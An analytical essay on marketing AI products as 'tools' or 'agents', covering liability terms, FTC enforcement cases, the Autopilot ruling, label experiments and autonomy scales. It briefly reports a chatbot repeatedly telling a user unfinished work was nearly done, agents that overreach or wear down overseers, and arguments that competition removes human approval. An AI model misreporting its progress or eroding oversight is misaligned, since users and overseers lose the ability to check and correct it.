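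Launch pages rarely mention who pays for a mistake. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024, which predate Dots, told users to check output for accuracy and capped the company's liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If the same cap applied to Dots, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if a Dot booked a non-refundable $3,000 trip for the wrong week.

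Anthropic's consumer terms may be stricter in Europe. A commenter in lpcvoid's March 2026 forum thread *Microsoft* quoted a clause that European visitors saw for the Pro and Max plans. It banned commercial or business use and excluded liability for lost profit or business. Anthropic's example of an agent involves filing receipts from a business trip. If the quotation is accurate, a European employee who used a personal plan for that task might be breaking the terms.

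| | Copilot (consumer version) | Dots | Claude (Pro and Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company calls it | "Personal AI companion" in 2025; a way to get to "finished work" in 2026 | "Always-on agents" in September; "proactive personal assistants" in December | An agent, when it has tools |
| What it can do unsupervised | Actions that don't count as sensitive | Watch bills, look for deals and apartments | Whatever the user has marked as always allowed |
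| What the user should check | All content before acting on it, and sensitive actions | Purchases, refund requests and whatever the user's rules reserve | Actions marked as needing approval |
| Who bears a loss | The user, under the October 2025 terms | Mostly the user, if the 2024 terms apply | The user, for business losses, under the European clause quoted in March |

All three companies let the user approve risky actions, and their terms leave the user with most of any loss. But people often approve actions they should refuse, as they did in Yan's experiment, so having an approval button does not mean the user could have prevented the loss.

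### How the law judges a promise

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. It considers an advertisement's overall impression, including anything the name or pictures imply. Sellers can usually use vague praise such as "remarkably capable", because buyers don't take it as a factual claim. Buyers are more likely to take "requires no supervision" as a factual claim, because it is much more specific.

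A company must also have evidence for a factual claim when it makes one, so it can break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true. Suppose a company advertises that its agent files expenses as accurately as an accountant, but hasn't tested the agent. If a later study showed that the agent was that accurate, that wouldn't excuse the original advertisement.

Small print can clarify a headline but usually can't correct one that it contradicts. A note telling users to check the totals is consistent with "Prepares your expenses for approval", but it contradicts "Does your expenses without supervision", because anyone who read only that headline would think the totals needed no checking. A warning in the terms of use is especially weak, since few people read the terms before they buy.

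The same warning may still matter in a private dispute. Terms of use are a contract between the company and the user, and a court might enforce them against the user, although courts in many countries won't enforce unfair consumer terms. The FTC isn't a party to that contract, so it can act against a misleading advertisement even if the user agreed to bear all losses.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, issued in January 2025, describes how the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. But when a user wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase about the incident. If users then typed in questions or concerns, it gave them all the same irrelevant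 reply. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly.

The FTC charged that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or unsupported by evidence when made. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own articles. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had also promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that it would stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but kept using the term.

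DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without "competent and reliable evidence", that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional. Such evidence means objective tests or studies by qualified people, using methods that the profession accepts. The FTC commissioners approved the order unanimously.

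The order would still let DoNotPay say that a product matched human lawyers if proper tests had shown it, but the evidence would have to fit the claim. A high score on a bar exam probably wouldn't show that a program writes good demand letters, since a lawyer writing one also has to find out what happened.

### An agent that "requires zero management"

Air AI sold software that made sales and customer service calls. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company told buyers its agent "requires zero management" and performed better than an average salesperson from the start. Buyers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package that included the software and business coaching, or up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software.

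The FTC alleged that the agent often couldn't place a call to a business, schedule an appointment or take down an email address. Buyers had to write answers to every question a caller might ask before the agent would work at all. One buyer spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. It hung up on people, read out parts of the script not meant for callers, and made up answers to questions he hadn't covered. He concluded he couldn't show it to the client.

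In March 2026, the FTC filed a proposed settlement with Air AI and its operators that included an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because they couldn't pay. They would pay $50,000 and could no longer sell business opportunities. The complaint alleged that they had taken roughly $19 million from customers, so the payment would return about a quarter of a cent on the dollar. Much of the case concerned false promises about earnings and refunds, so it is a limited guide to how the FTC would treat a company that only exaggerated its agent's independence.

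Enforcement has continued. In August, the FTC ordered Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). In all three cases, the FTC alleged that the product couldn't do what the seller advertised. A harder case would involve an agent that usually works but needs more checking than its marketing suggests.

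### Tesla's "Autopilot"

California's case against Tesla is closer to that situation. Tesla's Autopilot could steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver had to keep watching the road. In 2022, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla stated on its website that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that this warning contradicted the names and didn't make up for them.

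An administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading, and the department adopted that decision in December 2025. The penalty was a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, but the department put it on hold to give the company time to comply. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

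The decision supports the idea that a product's name can overstate its autonomy even when the seller also publishes an accurate warning. The legal test is what car buyers would understand by "Autopilot", though one could defend the name on the grounds that pilots also have to supervise a plane's autopilot. Whether the name changed how people drove is a separate question.

The ruling is weak support for calling "agent" misleading too. It applied California's rules on car advertising, and the FTC doesn't have to follow it. "Agent" is also a vaguer word. An estate agent, for instance, works independently but needs the client's consent to sell the house. A regulator would probably care more about claims like "built to handle everything", and about how prominently the seller explains what the user must still approve.

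### The companies' side

Companies can reasonably reply that they can't list every safe use of a general-purpose product. The same assistant might write a limerick, summarise a lease and suggest a diet, so a general instruction to check its output may be the only warning that covers everything. Ladders and medicines also carry warnings, and people don't usually take them to mean that the products don't work. If regulators treated every warning as evidence of false advertising, companies would probably publish fewer warnings.

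The FTC has accepted a related argument. It had penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, objected that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool. The FTC vacated the order in 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, October 2026). But that dispute was about what users might do with a product, so it doesn't protect a company that exaggerates what its own product can do. Ferguson himself wrote that businesses which exploit hype about AI to cheat people should "expect a knock on the door", and he supported the case against DoNotPay.

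Ferguson also rejects the idea that an agent's independence reduces anyone's responsibility. At an event in September 2026, he criticised humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and compared an agent to any other tool that follows instructions. His view counts against a business whose agent deceives customers, but it doesn't obviously help the agent's user. If an agent is only a tool, the person who instructed it seems responsible, which is roughly what Microsoft's clause on Actions provides. The clause fits less well when an agent acts before anyone asks, as OpenAI promises that Dots will.

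The point about general-purpose products is also weaker for uses that a company advertises. OpenAI can't test every errand that someone might give a Dot. But it chose the price-match refund as an example, so it could test a thousand of these refunds and publish how often the Dot read the shop's policy correctly. Users would find that figure much more useful than a warning to use the Dot at their own risk.

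A company could also offer to cover losses on the tasks it advertises. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost one subscriber in a hundred $500 a year. Covering those losses would cost the company an average of $5 per subscriber, out of $240 in annual fees. If the mistakes cost half of subscribers $500, the average would be $250, more than the fees. (These error rates are made up.) The company can find out which rate is closer to the truth much more easily than any single subscriber can. Buyers would therefore learn more from an offer to cover losses than from the word "trusted", though a refusal doesn't prove that an agent is unreliable, since companies sell most software on similar terms.

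## Does calling a system a tool or an agent change how people use it?

There is only weak evidence that calling a system an "agent" or a "coworker" is enough to make people check its output less carefully than they would check a tool's. A company can use these names and still describe accurately what its product does, but many critics object to them because they expect this effect. In the closest test so far, an experiment with managers, the label made no clear difference to the group as a whole. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that managers in this experiment caught 18% fewer errors when they thought the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot, but the drop came from a minority whose employers already list AI agents on their organisational charts.

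To test properly whether the name changes how people use a system, researchers would need to give people the same output for the same task, choose at random whether to call the system a tool or an agent, and count how many of its right and wrong answers people accept. Most studies of names and roles leave out at least one of these steps.

### Telling people that an AI has values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's "values", which the researchers made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions about topics such as family, work and religion.

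The AI's suggestions made up 36.4% of the finished text among people who saw no chart and 23.8% among those who saw the chart at the start. Two other groups first answered the survey themselves, and one of them saw a chart comparing their answers with the AI's. Neither group's share was significantly lower than that of the people who saw no chart. No group accepted a significantly smaller proportion of the suggestions it saw. The significance test appears to treat each text as the work of a different person, although everyone wrote two, so the main result is less certain than it looks.

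If the result holds, describing an AI in more human terms made people rely on it less, which is the opposite of what critics of "coworker" would expect. But the chart also presented the AI as something that might have a different point of view from theirs, which a job title doesn't do. The study also can't show whether people became better at checking, because questions about a person's favourite food have no wrong answer.

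### An "AI tool" and an "AI employee"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a proper test. The researchers gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions containing planted errors. They told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The drafts were the same in every case, and the analysis covers 813 managers.

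The main measure was an F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Managers could also request a second review. They earned money for doing so if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them.

| | All managers | Employer has no AI agents on its chart | Employer has AI agents on its chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score with "AI tool" | 48% | 49% | 44% |
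| Change with "AI employee" | −0.4 points | +1.5 points | −6.9 points |
| Requested a second review with "AI tool" | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Change with "AI employee" | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves with "AI tool" | 59% | 62% | 51% |
| Change with "AI employee" | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |

None of the changes in the first column is statistically significant. For managers whose employers had no AI agents on their charts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in F1 score runs from about 2.4 points worse to 5.4 points better. A large harmful effect is therefore unlikely for most managers, though a small one is possible.

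The headline figures come from the third column. A drop of 6.9 points from 44% is a relative fall of about 16%, the figure Wiles and colleagues give. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative fall of about 19%, so the 18% in the press probably refers to a later version of that figure. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm whose staff co-wrote the study, gives the 18% without saying that it applies only to some managers.

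This column is based on few managers. About 23% of those in the original survey worked for such employers, which would leave roughly 60 in each of the three groups. These employers also tended to be larger than the others, and their managers more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and use of AI did not explain the pattern, which makes it more credible. But the public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is private, so outsiders can't confirm that the researchers planned this comparison in advance.

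The introductions also differed in more than the name. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the budgets with it themselves. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, reported to them, appeared on the department's chart and had drafted the budgets. Managers might reasonably check the work of a system they had just started using more closely than that of one they had worked with for six months, whatever it was called.

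Wiles thinks the employee label makes managers feel that they are delegating. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares it to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then blaming Steve for a mistake. In her view, managers who asked for a second review were passing the problem on. But at employers with AI agents on their charts, the label made managers' decisions about a second review match their own performance about 17 percentage points more often. These managers had caught fewer errors, so they may have been asking for help because they needed it. The experiment ended before any second review, so we don't know whether more errors would have remained in the final documents.

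### Other comparisons of labels

An earlier trial with members of the public found no effect of framing on behaviour. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 494 people judged how urgently a patient needed care and then saw a program's advice. The advice changed the minds of 79.4% of people who saw the program presented as humanlike, 76.4% of those who saw it presented as AI, and 77.5% of those who saw a neutral description. The difference between the humanlike and neutral versions could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about nine percentage points in either direction. These figures don't show how many people took bad advice.

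Most other experiments measure opinions. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, in *Working With AI*, asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI as a teammate or as a tool, then asked them about team cohesion and trust. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how the words "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect acceptance of AI, and warns that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence about its effects. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that describing an AI as sentient changed people's reactions more than describing it as autonomous did. If that applies to products, a name that suggests feelings may affect users' reactions more than one that suggests independence.

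People's opinions of a system are poor evidence of how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that took the user's side in personal disputes. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Renaming a product could likewise change what people say about it without changing how they check it.

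### Studies of a single agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people used one agent, described in only one way. They had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

Students trusted the agent least (3.10) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task on which they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). A mistake in checking which version of an assignment to submit could have been more serious, but it didn't produce the same reaction, perhaps because students could verify the answer before anything happened. Some students were unhappy even with a good result, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret".

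The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the students would have thought of the same program if it had been called an "email tool". It shows that trust in an agent can vary from task to task while its name stays the same. The researchers didn't test whether the students would have made good use of the approval they wanted, and people in Yan's experiment often didn't.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account, joined group chats, scheduled meetings and reported software bugs, sometimes without being asked. Its developers gave it a friendly manner so that people would treat it as a teammate and not merely a tool.

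The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Users hadn't settled on what the agent was or how to behave towards it. Many thought it should earn its independence gradually, as a new colleague might. So introducing the agent as a teammate didn't simply make people accept it as one. Interviews are good for discovering reactions like these, which an experimenter might not think to measure. But the agent also had a friendly manner, had wide access and acted unprompted, and no team had the same agent under another description, so the study can't isolate the effect of calling it a teammate. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people caught.

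### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

The clearest evidence that a name changes expectations comes from cars. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The survey covered five systems that can steer and control speed but need constant supervision. Interviewers told each driver two of the systems' names, chosen at random, without giving the brand or describing what the system did (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*). They then asked which behaviours would be safe while using each system.

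| Share of drivers who thought it safe to | "Autopilot" | "ProPilot Assist" | "Traffic Jam Assist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with a passenger | 68% | 60% | 61% |
| Adjust the stereo | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Keep a foot away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 25% |
| Take their hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 21% |

Most of these figures come from IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022). With about 800 answers per name, the gap between 48% and 21% is far too large to be due to chance. The answers also didn't match what the systems could do. Digital Trends reports that Cadillac's Super Cruise does allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, yet fewer people thought this was safe with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot".

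Tesla objected, fairly, that the survey didn't represent the views of Tesla owners. The drivers were guessing about systems they mostly hadn't used, while owners have a manual, dashboard warnings and months of practice. Many of the drivers had also probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so some of the difference may reflect the product's reputation rather than its name. The survey also recorded only what people believed, not whether they kept their hands on the wheel.

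There are two further reasons not to apply the result directly to language models. "Autopilot" suggests specifically that the car will drive itself, while "agent" has many meanings. A driver must also watch the road continuously, while someone reviewing a report can stop and look something up. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that people who know only a product's name will use it to guess how much supervision the product needs, which probably applies to language models too. This matters most when people are using a product for the first time or deciding whether to buy it, which was the concern of California's ruling on "Autopilot".

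### Tone, abilities and experience

Companies rarely change only a system's name. Suppose a company renames its assistant an "agent", gives it a friendlier manner and lets it send email in the same update. If users then catch fewer errors, any of the three changes could be responsible. An experiment could separate the effects of name and manner by giving four groups the same drafts, each with a different combination of "tool" or "agent" and a plain or friendly manner. A second experiment could keep the name and manner fixed and vary what the system may do without asking.

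*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) shows that a humanlike tone is easy to change separately. Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, seven rules, such as avoiding "I" and leaving out greetings. Across 780 conversations about programming, humanlike expressions fell from 1,233 to 33. Miller argues that "I've fixed the bug" implies that somebody has checked the fix, while "Applied patch to line 42" encourages the reader to check it. This is plausible, but Miller didn't test it on users and calls it the most pressing open question. The answers also became 49% shorter, so a future study would have to rule out shorter answers as the cause of any improvement in checking.

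The little evidence on whether tone affects checking is mixed. The web-search experiment described earlier gave weak evidence that a warm manner makes people accept more wrong answers. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave children aged 8 to 10 the same partly wrong suggestions in a biology game, in either a friendly or an impersonal style. All four children with the friendly version questioned the suggestion. Of those with the impersonal version, two looked for evidence and one questioned it. The study had only 12 children, so it can't settle whether tone matters.

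People can also think of a system as a teammate without finding it especially helpful. In *Out of sync* (2026), students spent five weeks with one of two AI agents. Those with the more supportive agent used more words associated with teammates in their spoken reflections, but rated their agent less helpful than the other students rated theirs.

Over time, experience with a product may matter more than its name. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. A medical student who lost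 time to an invented figure also kept using his chatbot, which he said he had never trusted.

Calling a chatbot a "tool" may not tell people like these anything new if they already know it makes mistakes and use it anyway. But Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily chatbot users, so the study excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot without believing everything it writes, and the researchers didn't measure how often these users checked its answers.

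## Should these systems be presented as assistive tools or as autonomous agents?

The debate over tools and agents began before chatbots were commercial products. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that hoped to make future superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* proposed building "tool AI" instead. His example, in a passage later reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A tool works out which action would best serve some aim and explains it, while an agent works it out and does it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would turn tools into agents. If a person's approval takes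 up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, so a rival who removes the person has a large advantage. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to collect and what to compute. Karnofsky had anticipated the point about competition, and thought that anyone who released an agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution and that the remedy was to stop them. Both were writing about future systems, but many products now act as agents, as Branwen expected, and the same program can suggest an email or send it.

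### The case for "tool"

One reason to call a language model a tool is that somebody has to answer for its mistakes, and the model can't. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents the differing views of four groups of scientists and their replies to one another. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West wrote: "These models aren't research assistants. They are tools." They argued that a tool can't take responsibility for a mistake or learn from it as a researcher can, so its user has to know its limits. Marco Marelli and colleagues were more favourable to language models but agreed on this, contrasting models with students, whose supervisor can ask for their reasons, correct them, and learn over time how far to trust them.

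The four groups were discussing models from 2023 and 2024, but this argument still applies because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Bender and colleagues also expected small, purpose-built programs to beat language models at most scientific work. That looks much less likely now that language models are solving famous open problems.

They add that calling something a tool prompts people to ask whether it is the best one for the job. People are less likely to ask that about a colleague. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether a case exists could ask a language model, but looking it up in a legal database is safer.

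Some also hope that buyers who think of a product as a tool will expect to check its work. Perrier and Bennett argue that developers and users should stop treating language model agents as normal agents. We can rely on employees and companies partly because they stay recognisably the same from day to day. A small change in wording can alter a language model agent's plan, and two agents may share one model and differ only in their stored notes. Suppose a company tests an expenses agent for a month and approves it, and the vendor then replaces the underlying model. The agent keeps its name and manner, but the company's test results may no longer apply. Perrier and Bennett don't oppose using such agents, but they want developers to measure, before and after release, how consistently an agent keeps its goals and behaviour.

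Language models can behave differently when someone rewords a request. This is a good reason to test them, but not to call them tools, because people expect a tool to be at least as predictable as an employee. There is also little evidence that the name affects how carefully people check the output.

Supporters of the term "tool" may also hope to preserve expertise, since the person still does most of the work. Feng and colleagues associate the "copilot" metaphor with this arrangement, which they think is particularly useful for people learning a skill. But the arrangement would protect the skill whatever the seller called the system. Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, yet Branwen cites drivers who follow GPS directions as an example of lost skill. The colonoscopy software that may have weakened the Polish doctors' skills was also a tool in this sense, since it only pointed out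 possible growths.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and argue that nobody should build the most autonomous systems. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, decides which functions to run, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control. They saw benefits in partial autonomy but no clear benefit in full autonomy. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on how agents wear down their overseers.

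Their main historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of actions that nobody can undo, but it gives little reason to do the same for routine tasks such as filing receipts.

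Mitchell and colleagues also leave unclear which systems they would rule out. In the text, they define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table includes any model that creates and runs new code. A coding agent that writes a script and runs it in a sealed folder, with no internet access, would be fully autonomous by the table's definition but not the text's. Under either definition, their argument is about what to build. If a company has already built an agent that spends money, calling it a tool wouldn't make it safer.

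### The case for "agent" or "collaborator"

By Karnofsky's definition, a program that sends email or buys things isn't a tool. Someone who buys such a program as a tool may not think to ask which accounts it can reach, what it might do overnight, or how to undo its actions. Buyers need to know that a Dot can work alone, and they would learn this from OpenAI's heading "Dots can work on their own" but not from the word "tool". But the heading doesn't indicate how often a Dot gets things right, and a buyer could easily assume that a company wouldn't let it work alone unless it usually did.

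Eric Schulz and colleagues, in the exchange between scientists, argue that a language model is more like a human collaborator than a software tool. They expect this description to make people more careful, though its critics fear the reverse. People tend to assume that software is right, but they know that a research assistant can do excellent work and still get a reference wrong. Scientists also already have rules for working with fallible people, such as checking sources, describing their methods, and taking responsibility for what they publish. Schulz and colleagues described their own methods, disclosing that GPT-4 had written the first draft of their contribution from their meeting notes.

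They may be right about how people think of software, but they don't test this, and the "AI employee" label made no clear difference overall in the experiment with managers. The comparison with a research assistant also fails in one respect, because a model can be changed partway through a project, while an assistant remains the same person. While revising a paper, they found that they could no longer reproduce their results, probably because the provider had changed the model. In their reply to the other groups, they even called language models "a universal tool".

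The two sides, Schulz and colleagues and Bender and colleagues, agree about most of what a researcher should do, including checking the model's output and taking responsibility for it. Bender and colleagues pointed out that no published study had measured how much work this takes or how accurately researchers do it under pressure. That evidence matters more than whether the systems are called tools or agents, and the later study of 16 researchers at work didn't provide it.

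Another argument for "agent" is that some systems do better when people leave them alone. Branwen describes a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, were deciding more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Feng and colleagues also accept that users can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow. This fits the finding that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI is better.

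Chess is an unusually easy case, because every game has a clear result and a lost game harms nobody. Branwen's other examples include Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software caused enormous losses in 2012. Trading firms can't have many people approving decisions, so people may not find a fault in time. A seller who wants to say that a system works well alone therefore needs evidence from the task it will do, including what happens when the system fails.

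### Stating the autonomy for each task

A product may draft letters only on request but pay bills without asking, so neither "tool" nor "agent" describes all of it. A company could instead state how much autonomy the product has for each task. Engineers have long used scales to rate autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Regulators and carmakers use a similar scale for self-driving features.

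The framework uses the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | Who does what in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
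| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent divide the work. The user can edit the plan or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment or pause it, but not take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read a log or switch it off. |

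Because the level is a design choice, the scale tells a buyer something that the model's name doesn't.

The names of the levels can mislead, though. *Defining AI Agents* presents this scale alongside one by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role. A "consultant" on their scale is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas on the scale by Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user, and the AI runs the project. A buyer who saw only "consultant level" on a product page could take it to mean either. Morris and colleagues also reserve "AI as an agent" for full autonomy, so most products now sold as agents wouldn't qualify.

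Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it after a change such as giving the agent access to a database. This would partly address the worry that an agent can change while its name stays the same. But the level is only a rough guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own (level 5) is about as risky as one that needs a single click of approval to do so (level 4).

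Most people seem to want something between a tool that waits for instructions and an agent that does everything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

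| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

About 69% of all answers on how much of a task to hand over fell between "none" and "the entire amount". For personal finance, almost as many answers were "the entire amount" as "none", so a single default setting won't suit everybody.

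Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find possible appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers give only limited support for this conclusion. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 66.2% included a request for the AI to help and 48.0% included a request for it to do the task itself, with some including both. Only 8.8% explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, not who should approve it.

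The survey also can't show what is safe to delegate. The respondents imagined agents instead of using them, and 88% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People who want to approve an agent's actions may not judge those actions well, as Yan's experiment with overreaching agents showed.

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, the fourth group in the scientists' exchange, would keep certain decisions for people however capable AI becomes. In science, people would choose which problems to work on, and human understanding would remain a goal even if an AI could predict accurately without it. They argue that only people are accountable, because only people have ultimate control over their actions and voluntarily accept rules about them, and that treating an AI as a genuine collaborator would mean treating it as a person.

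Schulz and colleagues would let an AI choose research topics, within legal and ethical limits, if it had a good record of choosing fruitful ones. Botvinick and Gershman want human values to determine the direction of research, and errors aren't their main worry, so better performance can't settle the disagreement. Some office work raises the same issue, though most doesn't. An agent might predict accurately how much a client would win in court, but the client should still decide whether to settle, because an apology may matter more to them than the money.

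### Three questions that one label blurs

A label such as "tool" or "agent" can seem to answer three separate questions: what the system does, what it can be trusted to do unchecked, and who is responsible for the result. A thermostat adjusts the heating all night without anyone's approval, and people rarely check it, but they don't hold it responsible for the heating bill. A trainee lawyer may write a whole brief, but a senior lawyer checks it and is responsible for it in court.

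Bender and colleagues argue well about who is responsible for the result, but their argument doesn't show that the system acts only when instructed. OpenAI's heading correctly describes what Dots do, but it isn't evidence that they do it well. Schulz and colleagues are right that people should check a model's work, but a model, unlike a human collaborator, can't share the blame for a mistake.

Even the test of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose mixes up two of these questions, how much help an agent needs and how much its design involves the user. An agent would attempt a set of tasks alone, then with a person's approvals, then with more and more help, until it met a chosen standard. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would therefore get a low autonomy level, although its design gives it a lot of autonomy. The test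 would still help buyers judge how much checking an agent needs.

Imagine a product called Docket that drafts and files court papers. It files briefs only after a lawyer approves them, but it files routine requests for more time without asking. In the company's tests, 4 in 1,000 of those requests and 90 in 1,000 of the briefs contained a serious mistake. (The product and figures are made up.) The company is considering three labels:

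1. "Docket is an AI drafting tool for lawyers."
2. "Docket is an autonomous agent that handles your court filings."
3. "Docket works at level 4 and asks for your approval before consequential filings."

| | What Docket does | What it can do unchecked | Who answers for the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | Leaves out that it files anything | Gives no error rates, but hints that a lawyer should check | Suggests the lawyer, without saying so |
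| Label 2 | Leaves out that briefs need approval | Gives no error rates, and suggests that nothing needs checking | Leaves this out |
| Label 3 | Leaves out which filings it makes without asking | Gives no error rates, and suggests that only some filings need checking | Leaves this out |

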